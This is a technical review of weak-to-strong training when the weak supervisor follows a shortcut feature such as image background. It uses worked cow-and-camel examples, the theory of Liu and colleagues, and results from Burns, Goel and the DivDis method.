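# Training a strong student to avoid a shortcut its weak supervisor also uses

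## Weak labels, shortcut features and when the right rule still fits the labels

In weak-to-strong training, a capable machine-learning model (the strong student) learns from labels produced by a less capable source (the weak supervisor), which may be a smaller model or a person. The student has already gone through pretraining, in which it formed general-purpose representations from large amounts of data. The supervisor's labels, called weak labels because some of them are wrong, then steer the student towards one particular task. Researchers hope the student will end up more accurate than the labels it learned from.

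Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed this as a stand-in for a problem that is hard to study directly, namely how people could supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. They put a small model in the person's place. First they fine-tune the small model (train it further on a narrow task) with correct labels and have it label a fresh set of examples. Then they fine-tune a large model on those weak labels. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what it can do under perfect supervision. The score is the performance gap recovered:

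PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. On language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap with GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level supervisor.

With unlimited data, as Burns and colleagues point out, a student that fits its weak labels should become a copy of the supervisor, mistakes included, so it isn't obvious why any of the gap should close. They are optimistic because a strong pretrained model may already represent the task well, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task to do. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual assumptions in later theory about what stops the copying: the student has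 more representational capacity than the supervisor, or its training includes heavier regularisation (a penalty or constraint that keeps it from fitting every detail), or training stops before the student has absorbed the supervisor's errors.

Whichever of these applies, the outcome depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) derives error bounds in which a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making further errors elsewhere. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a related result for linear students and squared loss, where the student inherits the part of the error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two possible worlds, but the student's error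 is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Wrong labels do the most harm when they follow a pattern that the student can easily learn. Burns and colleagues warn of such systematic errors, but they leave open how different kinds of bias in the weak labels affect the student. A supervisor that relies on a shortcut makes errors that are both systematic and easy to learn.

### Intended features and shortcut features

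*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Suppose someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels, and most of the cow photographs show green pasture while most of the camel photographs show desert. The classifier learns to sort the photographs by landscape, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

The animal's shape is the intended feature here because it determines the correct label. The background is a shortcut feature, or spurious feature, because it usually goes with the correct label but does not determine it. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. A cow on grass is an aligned example, because its shape and background both indicate the label "cow". A cow on sand is a conflict example, because its shape indicates "cow"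 but its background indicates "camel".

Conflict examples are usually rare, so a model can get nearly all of them wrong and still have high average accuracy. Researchers therefore group the test examples by label and shortcut feature (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, camels on sand) and report the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst.

Most of this literature uses the Waterbirds benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), combining photographs of birds with photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background, water or land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The validation and test sets divide each kind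 of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. There are 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image network on these data with the usual objective of minimising average error. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, but 60.0% on the worst group, where guessing would give 50%. The training labels were all or nearly all correct. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version with corrected labels, "Corrected Waterbirds", which implies that the original has some mistakes. A network can therefore learn a shortcut even when almost every training label supports the intended rule.

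### Why the easier feature tends to win

Part of the reason is that background colour is very easy to use and relying on it barely hurts the training loss, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes in its discussion of classifying cows and camels. If a rule is right on 95% of the training images, only the errors on the other 5% push the model to learn anything else. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the shortcut's complexity and its correlation with the label in a synthetic dataset, and found that a simpler or more strongly correlated shortcut also delays the learning of the intended feature.

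A second set of runs by Sagawa and colleagues suggests a problem for weak-to-strong training. When they stopped ordinary training early, average test accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. With a strong penalty on large weights, the figures were 95.7% and 21.3%. Early stopping and regularisation are two of the standard explanations for how a student avoids its supervisor's errors, yet on Waterbirds, with good labels, the networks trained with either one did poorly on examples that contradict the shortcut. These networks had no weak supervisor, but if the same happens with weak labels, a student that filters out its supervisor's scattered mistakes may also filter out the few labels that would have corrected the shortcut.

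For a comparison across many features it helps to have a number. Take two features A and B, and train a classifier only on examples where they agree, so that both fit the labels perfectly. Then test it on conflict examples and average its log-odds for A's label over B's. Call this margin D(A, B). Feature strength is a single number S for each feature, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ S(A) − S(B)

Feature strength works much like a chess rating, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score. It depends on the training method as well as the model, so features rank differently under full fine-tuning than under a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's frozen internal activations. In small language models, the language a passage is written in is a very strong feature. The weakest features include whether the passage contains falsehoods and whether it goes along with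 a user's mistaken claim. When a classifier is trained to detect lies, many quirks of style that happen to accompany lying in the training data therefore have an advantage over falsehood itself.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning, and wrote prompts that indicated which one they wanted. Most of their methods found political leaning whichever one the prompt asked for. In comments from a news site, the methods similarly favored toxicity over other features related to civility. The methods used either no labels or labels from a much easier task, so the results are evidence about which features are prominent inside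 a model when no biased supervisor is involved. Still, a weak supervisor that shares the model's preference is unlikely to make the less prominent feature easier to learn.

### A supervisor that follows the shortcut

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, of which 950 are aligned and 50 are conflict examples. It gives 40 of the 50 conflict examples the label suggested by the shortcut, the background, so its shortcut-following rate, s, is 40/50 = 0.8. It also mislabels 38 of the aligned examples, with no particular pattern.

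We can compare two simple rules with these weak labels: the intended rule, which uses the animal and is always correct, and the shortcut rule, which uses the background.

| Photographs | Number | Shortcut rule matches the weak label | Intended rule matches the weak label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, correct weak label | 912 | 912 | 912 |
| Aligned, wrong weak label | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict, weak label follows the background | 40 | 40 | 0 |
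| Conflict, weak label follows the animal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 952 | 922 |

The shortcut rule fits the weak labels better, by 30 photographs. A student that succeeds in fitting its labels, and has only these two rules to choose from, will end up sorting landscapes. The scattered mistakes have no influence on the choice, since the two rules give the same answer on every aligned example. Only the conflict examples count. If there are c of them, then

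matches of the shortcut rule − matches of the intended rule = c(2s − 1)

which is 50 × 0.6 = 30 here. The sign changes at s = 0.5.

Average accuracy would hide the problem. Measured against clean labels (labels known to be correct from another source), the supervisor is right on 922 photographs. A student that always follows the background is right on all 950 aligned photographs, so it scores 95.0% against its supervisor's 92.2%. If the ceiling is 100%, its PGR is 2.8/7.8, or about 0.36, which counts as weak-to-strong generalisation by the usual measure. But on the conflict examples the student scores zero, compared with the supervisor's 20%. On a test set with equal numbers of aligned and conflict examples, the supervisor would score 58% and the student 50%. Anyone who reports a gain under a biased supervisor therefore needs to say what the test set contained.

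A third way to fit the labels is to copy the supervisor on all 1,000 photographs, including the mistakes that look random. Calling them random is a simplification. As Lang and colleagues stress, a supervising model's errors are a fixed function of the input, with no outside process corrupting the labels, and a student with enough capacity could in principle learn that function. The 38 random-looking mistakes are relatively harmless because no simple feature predicts them, while one does predict the other 40.

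This distinction also limits where the theory applies. Lang and colleagues assume that the supervisor's error rate is below one half in each class. If the mistakes fall evenly on cows and camels, this supervisor's error rate is 7.8% in each class, well below one half. But their framework also allows a finer division of the data, and if cows on sand are treated as a separate group, the error rate in that group is 80% and the assumption fails. The neighbourhood condition behind their bounds is also doubtful for this group. It requires wrongly labelled examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours of the same class, and a cow on sand has such neighbours only if the student's representation places it near other cows rather than near other pictures of sand.

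### Three situations

Whether the intended rule still fits the labels depends on the conflict examples and on who labelled them. Three situations need separate treatment.

(a) The labelled data contain no conflict examples. If all 1,000 photographs were aligned and the supervisor mislabelled 40 of them, each rule would match 960 labels. The student would then learn whichever rule it finds easier, which depends on feature strength. This happens in real benchmarks. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses several datasets, including Waterbirds, where minority examples make up 5% of the original training data, and ImageNet-9, where the shortcut is again the background and there are no minority examples in the original training data.

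(b) The labelled data contain conflict examples, and most of them carry the shortcut's label (s above one half), as with the supervisor just described. The intended rule fits the labels worse than the shortcut rule does, so fitting them more closely pushes the student further toward the shortcut.

(c) The labelled data contain conflict examples, and most of them carry the correct label (s below one half). With s = 0.2 the counts swap, so the intended rule matches 952 labels and the shortcut rule matches 922. Standard benchmarks are an example of this case, with s close to zero and a little noise.

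Ordinary training can still fail in situation (c). On Waterbirds, the intended rule fits nearly every training label and the shortcut rule fits about 95% of them, yet ordinary training gets only 60% on the worst group. But the labels do contain evidence against the shortcut, and a method can try to give it more weight. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) considers the extreme case of a learner that requires consistency across every example. If grass appears in only 80% of the cow pictures, such a learner could work out from one dataset that grass is not what makes something a cow. The paper also notes that if some images labelled "cow" contain no cow, the learner may discard the features of cows as well. With the 1,000 weak labels above, a strict consistency requirement would reject both rules, and a looser one would keep the shortcut.

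Most of the corrective methods were developed for the first or the last of these situations. Training several rules that disagree makes sense when all of them fit the labels, as they do when there are no conflict examples. Giving extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong makes sense when those are mostly conflict examples with correct labels. Neither condition holds when the supervisor labels most conflict examples by the shortcut. The intended rule may then not be among the rules that fit the labels best, and the extra weight may go to examples with wrong labels.

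The Waterbirds results give a rough idea of how likely a biased supervisor is to put its student in situation (b). With only two possible labels, every mistake on a conflict example agrees with the shortcut, so s is one minus the accuracy on conflict examples. If the three networks of Sagawa and colleagues were used as weak supervisors, the one with standard training would follow the shortcut on 40% of examples in its worst group, the one with the strong penalty on about 79%, and the one that stopped early on about 93%. These rates would be somewhat lower across both minority groups together, and Sagawa and colleagues did not train a student on these outputs. The networks' average accuracies are similar, at 97.3%, 95.7% and 93.8%, so it is hard to tell from them that the intended rule fits the worst-group labels better than the shortcut does for the first network but worse for the other two.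 A mild bias gives situation (c), with errors concentrated in the conflict examples, while a strong bias gives situation (b).

Collecting more varied data does not help by itself. Liu and colleagues distinguish between spurious correlations that weak labels pick up from the supervisor's labelled training data and those they pick up from the unlabelled examples it then labels for the student. In the cow-and-camel example, the supervisor's training determines s, and the choice of photographs determines the number of conflict examples. More cows on beaches would weaken the shortcut if the labels were clean, but they strengthen it when this supervisor provides the labels. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 photographs were conflict examples, with s still at 0.8 and the error rate on aligned photographs still at 4%. The shortcut rule would then match 880 weak labels and the intended rule 580, so the shortcut's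 lead would grow from 30 to 300.

No one can tell situation (b) from situation (c) by looking at the weak labels either. Suppose the task had been to sort landscapes, and the animals were the distraction. The same 1,000 labels would then come from a supervisor that is right on 40 of the 50 conflict examples, and the best-fitting rule would be the correct one. Li and Cai prove a version of this for their linear students. They construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' outputs and every possible trained student look identical, but training on a given supervisor's labels produces a student that outperforms the supervisor in one world and makes the student worse in the other. Without clean labels, any procedure for deciding between the two worlds errs at least half the time in one of them, however much unlabelled data it has.

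## Plain fine-tuning on the labels of a biased supervisor

The simplest response to a biased supervisor is to ignore the bias and train the student on all the weak labels with an ordinary loss. Liu and colleagues study the result most directly, in both theory and experiments. Their results depend on the share of conflict examples in two datasets. η_l is the share in the labelled data that trained the supervisor, and η_u is the share in the unlabelled data that the supervisor then labels for the student. For a supervisor trained on the standard Waterbirds images, η_l = 0.05. Whoever collects new photographs for the student has some control over η_u.

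### A regression model of cows and camels

In the theory, labels are numbers instead of classes, and each input has two kinds of features. The core feature z is a long list of d_z independent numbers, and the correct label is a fixed linear function of z. The supervisor's training labels contain random noise with variance σ². The group feature ξ is much shorter and indicates whether the example is typical. It has mean zero in the majority group and μ in the minority group, with variance σ_ξ² in both. In the cow-and-camel case, z describes the animal, and ξ describes whether the background is the usual one for that animal.

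Typicality alone carries no information about the label, so the shortcut enters through the background, which is the product of animal and typicality. A typical cow stands on grass, for example, and an untypical one stands on sand. Both models therefore receive z itself and products of z with certain directions of ξ, and a model that puts weight on these products is using the background. The student has p_S − 1 such directions, no more than the supervisor's p_T − 1 (T for "teacher"). Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong model needs fewer because it learned in pretraining where cows and camels live, so it can encode typicality simply.

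The supervisor fits n labelled examples by least squares and labels N new ones, and the student fits those outputs by least squares. The test data have their own conflict share, η_t, which is 0 for aligned examples only, 1 for conflict examples only and 0.5 for a balanced test. The results concern excess risk, the mean squared error beyond what noise in the test labels makes unavoidable, in the limit where d_z, n and N all grow in fixed proportion. For the supervisor it tends to

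σ² (d_z/n) × [ p_T + (η_t − η_l)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ² ]

The factor in front is the label noise times the number of core dimensions per labelled example. Inside the bracket, p_T is the usual error from estimating many weights from noisy labels, and the other term is the error due to the shortcut. μ_T is the part of μ that lies along the supervisor's directions, so ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's representation. That distance adds more error as the test data differ more from the mix the supervisor trained on.

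For the student, the excess risk tends to

σ² (d_z/n) × [ 1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(η_u − η_l) μ_T + (η_t − η_u) Ξ μ_S‖² / σ_ξ² ] + remainder

The remainder is proportional to d_z/N, so it is negligible when there is plenty of unlabelled data. The matrix Ξ measures how similarly the two models represent the group feature. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between one of the supervisor's directions and one of the student's. The sum of the squared entries, ‖Ξ‖², ranges from 0, when the supervisor's directions are all orthogonal to the student's, to p_S − 1, when the supervisor's directions span all of the student's.

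The two extremes show why similarity matters. If the models use identical directions, η_u cancels out and the student's formula becomes the supervisor's, so the student gains nothing. If the directions have nothing in common, the student's bracket shrinks to

1 + (η_u − η_l)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ²

Such a student cannot reproduce how the supervisor's errors vary with the background. It can only learn the average of those errors over the unlabelled data, and this averaging removes much of the error.

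The squared difference arises because a line fitted to noisy points is less reliable farther from the middle of the data. The middle of the supervisor's training data is its average group feature, η_l μ_T, but the student averages the supervisor's errors around η_u μ_T. The expected squared error grows with the squared distance between these two values.

Some numbers make this concrete. Take p_T = 3, ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² = 10, no similarity, unlimited unlabelled data and a balanced test. In units of σ² d_z/n, the formulas give:

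| Conflict share, supervisor's data (η_l) | Conflict share, student's data (η_u) | Supervisor's excess risk | Student's excess risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.03 | 1.00 | 4.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.03 | 3.03 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.03 | −0.03 |

When the shares match, the student does equally well under either supervisor. The biased supervisor produces the larger gain only because it performs worse to begin with, so gains are a poor way to compare students of different supervisors. When the shares differ, the student can end up worse than its supervisor, as in the last row. In an example from Liu and colleagues with η_l = 0.4 and η_u = 0.1, the student does worse than its supervisor on a balanced test if ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² exceeds 12.5(p_T − 1), no matter how many examples the supervisor labels. The best η_u is close to η_l when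 the models differ a lot, but it can be further from η_l when they share directions.

In the second row, the student's error is also the same on aligned and conflict examples. Liu and colleagues note that when the models are dissimilar and the unlabelled data is balanced, the student has equal error on both groups even if the supervisor is biased, although its overall error is higher. A small gap in error between groups is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good.

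### Experiments with five vision models

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on real images with five pretrained vision networks: ResNet-18, CLIP ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-L, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and MAE ViT-B/16. They froze each network and trained only a classification head. In each of the ten possible pairs, the network that was more accurate on the dataset served as the student.

Besides Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, they used BFFHQ and BG-COCO. BFFHQ is a set of face photographs in which gender is a shortcut for age. They built BG-COCO by placing cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Conflict examples make up 0.5% of the original training data in BFFHQ and 5% in BG-COCO. The test sets were balanced, so a student could not score well by following the shortcut.

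One supervisor was trained on balanced data and another on data with the original imbalance. The share of conflict examples in the student's data was then raised. The table shows in how many of the ten pairs the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor changed in the predicted direction. ImageNet-9 has no well-defined worst group.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor: gain rose (average accuracy) | Balanced supervisor: gain rose (worst group) | Biased supervisor: gain fell (average accuracy) | Biased supervisor: gain fell (worst group) |
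|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

The results in the right half, where the supervisor is biased, are the surprising ones. The average gain was positive on all four datasets when the student's data had the original imbalance, and it shrank as the data became more balanced. The supervisor and the number of unlabelled examples stayed the same, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. Balancing the data is a standard remedy for shortcut learning when the labels are correct, but here it usually made the student less accurate. The pattern has exceptions, and the ten pairs are not independent, since each network appears in four of them.

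One simple explanation is that adding conflict photographs makes the student's inputs more varied but its labels much worse. In the running example, when the number of conflict photographs rises from 50 to 500 in 1,000, the supervisor gives 420 wrong labels instead of 78.

If the supervisor instead follows the shortcut on only 30% of conflict photographs, the same change raises the number of wrong labels from 53 to 170, but it also raises the intended rule's lead over the shortcut rule from 20 labels to 200. A student that only had to choose between those two rules should then do better with balanced data. So the drop in accuracy could mean that many of these supervisors followed the shortcut on most conflict examples, as in situation (b), or that the heads absorbed part of the supervisor's error without fully adopting either rule, as in the theory. Gains in accuracy can't distinguish these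 explanations because they don't show how often each supervisor followed the shortcut.

The result is also limited because the experiments trained only a head on frozen networks, as last-layer retraining does. They did not test full fine-tuning, which lets the student change its features as well. For cases where the gain shrinks, Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student on the examples it labels most confidently.

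### A bias that more data does not remove

The theory's main limitation is that it assumes the supervisor, like the student, has access to z and can therefore represent the right rule exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labelled data, the supervisor learns that rule whatever the value of η_l. In the formulas, the factor σ² d_z/n multiplies the shortcut terms as well as the others, so the harm from the shortcut vanishes if the labels have no noise or the supervisor has enough labels.

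The supervisor in the theory is therefore unreliable on conflict examples but not biased towards the shortcut. Over repeated draws of the label noise, its error on a given example is as likely to be positive as negative. If we classified its outputs by sign, it would get any given conflict example right more often than not, so its average shortcut-following rate would be below one half. A particular supervisor could still do worse by chance. But the theory doesn't cover supervisors whose bias would persist however many examples they had seen, such as a person who has always identified cows by the pasture around them or a model too weak to recognise the animal.

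A small calculation shows what such a supervisor would do to a student. Code the animal as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background as +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Suppose the weak labels are right on all aligned photographs and follow the background on a random share s of the conflict ones. A student that sees both features and fits unlimited weak labels by least squares learns these weights:

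animal: 1 − s  background: s

On a conflict example the two features have opposite signs, so the student follows the background whenever s is above one half. With s = 0.8, the background has weight 0.8 and the other feature has weight 0.2. These weights are the same for any nonzero share of conflict examples. If there are none (situation (a)), the labels determine only the sum of the weights, and adding conflict examples labelled by this supervisor would give the background the larger weight.

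A student that cannot see the background does much better. Its single weight, on the animal, equals 1 − 2sη_u. At s = 0.8 this weight stays positive until conflict examples exceed 62.5% of the data, so below that point the student labels every photograph correctly despite its supervisor's errors. This is the most extreme case of the protection that dissimilarity gives in Liu and colleagues' formula. But a strong pretrained vision model can probably detect grass and sand. Its protection then depends on whether it has a weaker tendency than its supervisor to use them, and neither this calculation nor the theory shows whether it does.

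Giving the supervisor more labelled data with the same share of conflict examples could separate the two kinds of bias. If its errors on conflict examples are due to noise, they should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. If they level off, the bias is persistent.

### How much students copy

Language model experiments that did not introduce a known shortcut still give some evidence of how readily students adopt their supervisors' errors. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best point raised the performance gap recovered by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels. Using the weak labels to choose when to stop gave only about a third of that improvement.

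Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. The agreement rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. In the running example, the supervisor is right on 922 photographs, but the shortcut rule matches 952 of the supervisor's labels. At least 30 of those matches must be shared errors, and the true number is 40.

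In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models find it hard to fit the errors of other, smaller models, at least with limited data. In their initial tests with artificial errors, the student generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. This probably won't protect against a shortcut, because a simple feature predicts the errors it causes, which makes them easy to imitate. Burns and colleagues also warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision, because future models trained on large amounts of human text may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including mistakes.

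Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at the overlap before the weak-to-strong training starts. Two accurate models agree often by chance, so they adjust for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. In the running example, which is a choice between two labels, the formula gives κ = 0.60 for the supervisor and the shortcut rule, which agree on 95.2% of photographs, against 88.0% by chance. The supervisor and the intended rule agree on 92.2%, exactly the chance level, so κ = 0.

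Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. The more a supervisor and an untrained student overlapped in this sense, the less the student gained from the weak labels, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that reflects differences in accuracy. After they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so overlap accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. They trained the students with a loss that rewards confidence, so this isn't quite plain fine-tuning, and they note that a correlation does not establish a cause. The direction still agrees with the theory of Liu and colleagues, although that theory concerns overlap in representations and Goel and colleagues measured overlap in answers.

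Disagreement with the supervisor can also be a bad sign. Goel and colleagues examined test questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained on the weak labels got 42.2% of these right, which indicates that the supervisor had passed on some of its knowledge. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model trained on correct labels got right, the students scored 71.9%, so most of these errors did not carry over. But these averages cover mistakes of every kind, and students could copy errors caused by a shortcut at a quite different rate.

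In a separate comparison of 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that larger students copy less, because Burns and colleagues widened the gap between student and supervisor, while Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. A large gap may protect a student from mistakes that come from its supervisor's lack of skill, but it offers less reassurance about a shortcut that both models find easy.

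### What theories of feature elicitation assume

Another line of theory attributes weak-to-strong gains to elicitation, in which weak labels bring out features a strong model can already represent or easily learn. A strong student presumably has good features for animals, so elicitation could help with our problem, depending on which features the supervisor's labels bring out.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies images made of patches, some of which carry an easy signal and some a hard one. In an image of a dog, the face might be easy and the tail hard. The supervisor, a linear network, can use only the easy signal and does no better than chance on images that have just the hard one. The student is a small nonlinear network with no pretraining. It can learn the hard signal from images that have both signals, because the easy signal lets the supervisor label those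 images correctly. With abundant data, the student can reach almost zero test error before it has fitted all the weak labels. If training continues until it fits them all, its error rises to nearly the supervisor's level.

Part of this carries over to shortcuts. On aligned photographs, a supervisor that uses only the background still gives the right label, and the student can learn about the animal from that label. But both of Oh and colleagues' signals always indicate the true label, so there are no conflict examples, such as an image that pairs a dog's tail with a cat's face. The supervisor's errors on hard images are random, so the student has no consistent wrong rule to learn from them. Oh and colleagues' description includes grass in the background, but as noise unrelated to the label.

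*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) models a student that is closer to a pretrained one. The student's task is to learn a reward, a score for a model's responses, that depends on one direction in a high-dimensional space. Pretraining gives the student a smaller subspace that contains this direction, but not the direction itself. The paper proves that training on a supervisor's outputs turns a constant fraction of the student's relevant neurons towards the target, while preserving the features the student needs for other tasks.

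Awano and Suzuki's proof assumes that every neuron of the supervisor already points almost exactly in the target direction. The theorem cannot guarantee that the student gets closer to the target than the supervisor's errors allow. They say the student surpasses its supervisor because it learns the target while keeping other abilities the supervisor never had, not because it corrects the supervisor on the target task.

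A shortcut-following supervisor falls well outside these conditions. In Awano and Suzuki's simulation, the subspace has 128 dimensions, so the theorem allows a misalignment of the order of 1/√128, or about 0.09, where 0 means perfect alignment. A rule that weights the animal 0.2 and the background 0.8, with the two directions at right angles, has a misalignment of about 0.76. In this method, the student learns about the target only from the supervisor's outputs and the choice of subspace. If that subspace also contains the background direction, training would presumably turn the student's neurons towards the background.

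## Diversify and Disambiguate: several rules that fit the same labels

Plain fine-tuning teaches a student one rule, even when several fit the labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed DivDis, which trains several rules together and leaves the choice between them for later. In the cow-and-camel case, it needs labelled source photographs, in which cows stand on grass and camels on sand, and unlabelled target photographs, in which the animals also appear on the other background. A rule about animals and a rule about backgrounds both fit the source labels. Once the network has learned both, a person can tell which is right by labelling one photograph of a cow in the desert.

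Lee and colleagues used the benchmarks' own labels, which are all or nearly all correct. We can only judge what DivDis would do with a weak supervisor's labels by looking at its objective and a few experiments with similar conditions.

### Near-optimal rules

Let F be all the rules a network can represent, and L(f) the expected loss of rule f on the source distribution. The near-optimal set at tolerance ε is

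F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

When ε is small, any two members give almost the same answers on source data, so more source data can't separate them. They may still differ on the target data. Lee and colleagues therefore treat two rules as equivalent if they give the same answer on every target example, which reduces a vast space of functions to a finite set of answer patterns. They aim to find a few rules that together cover this set.

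### The objective

DivDis uses one network with a shared body and several heads, usually two. Each training step takes a batch of source examples and a batch of target examples, and computes three quantities.

The first is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of each head on the source labels, L_xent(f_i), which keeps every head consistent with those labels. The second is the mutual information between the predictions ŷ_i and ŷ_j of each pair of heads on the target data:

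L_MI(f_i, f_j) = D_KL( p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is zero when one head's answer carries no information about the other's. A head could achieve this trivially by calling every target photograph a cow, so a third term compares each head's overall mix of labels with an expected mix p(y), which can be copied from the source data:

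L_reg(f_i) = D_KL( p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y) )

The full objective is a weighted sum:

Σ_i L_xent(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i L_reg(f_i)

A step costs about twice as much as in ordinary training, mainly because of the second batch.

Simply rewarding the heads for disagreeing could produce a rule and its exact opposite, which disagree on every photograph while using the same feature, as Lee and colleagues point out. A head's mutual information with its opposite is the same as with a copy of itself. If the head labels half the target photographs "cow", that value is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the target data contain equal numbers of the four combinations of animal and background, the animal rule and the background rule agree on half the photographs and their mutual information is zero. This value depends on the mix rate, the share of target examples on which the two rules disagree.

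With this even mix, independence is enough to pick out the animal rule. Suppose one head follows the background and the other labels every aligned photograph correctly, outputting "cow" for cows on grass and "camel" for camels on sand. The second head's answers are independent of the background only if it also outputs "camel" for every camel on grass and "cow" for every cow on sand.

### From a toy task to photographs

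Lee and colleagues first tried DivDis on points in a plane. The source data have one label in the upper-left quadrant and the other in the lower-right, so either coordinate predicts the label perfectly. The target data fill all four quadrants, and the correct label depends only on the horizontal coordinate. Both heads learned similar boundaries for roughly the first 100 steps, then diverged until each depended on a different coordinate. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves a matching result for a version that trains the heads one after the other. If the first head has learned the wrong coordinate and the target data are balanced, the best second head is the correct rule.

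In a harder test, Lee and colleagues removed all conflict examples from the source data of several benchmarks, so that the shortcut predicted every training label. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, and MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. The shortcut in MultiNLI is negation words. They compared DivDis with ordinary training and with two methods that reweight the training data, Just Train Twice and Group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

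| Dataset (intended feature / shortcut) | Ordinary training | Better of the two reweighting methods | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird / background) | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA (mouth open / lipstick) | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA (attractive / smiling) | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA (heavy makeup / big lips) | 23.0 | 49.3 | 73.5 |
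| MultiNLI (contradiction / negation words) | 22.8 | 40.5 | 71.5 |

The comparison is uneven because DivDis had unlabelled target data and 16 target labels for choosing a head, while the reweighting methods had no conflict examples to give more weight to. A better control is an ordinary pair of models with the same procedure for choosing between them. This control reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so most of the gain comes from training the heads to differ. DivDis without the label-mix term reached 77.5%.

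Lee and colleagues also compared how much different methods gain from clean target labels. One baseline added the labeled target examples to the source data and trained as usual. The other retrained only the last layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 target labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either baseline with 128. DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two trained rules, while the baselines have to learn the intended rule from them.

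On the standard Waterbirds data, which include conflict examples with correct labels, DivDis's advantage over Just Train Twice depends on tuning. With each method tuned for average accuracy, DivDis reached 81.0% on the worst group and Just Train Twice reached 62.5%. With each tuned for worst-group accuracy, DivDis reached 85.6% and Just Train Twice reached 86.7%.

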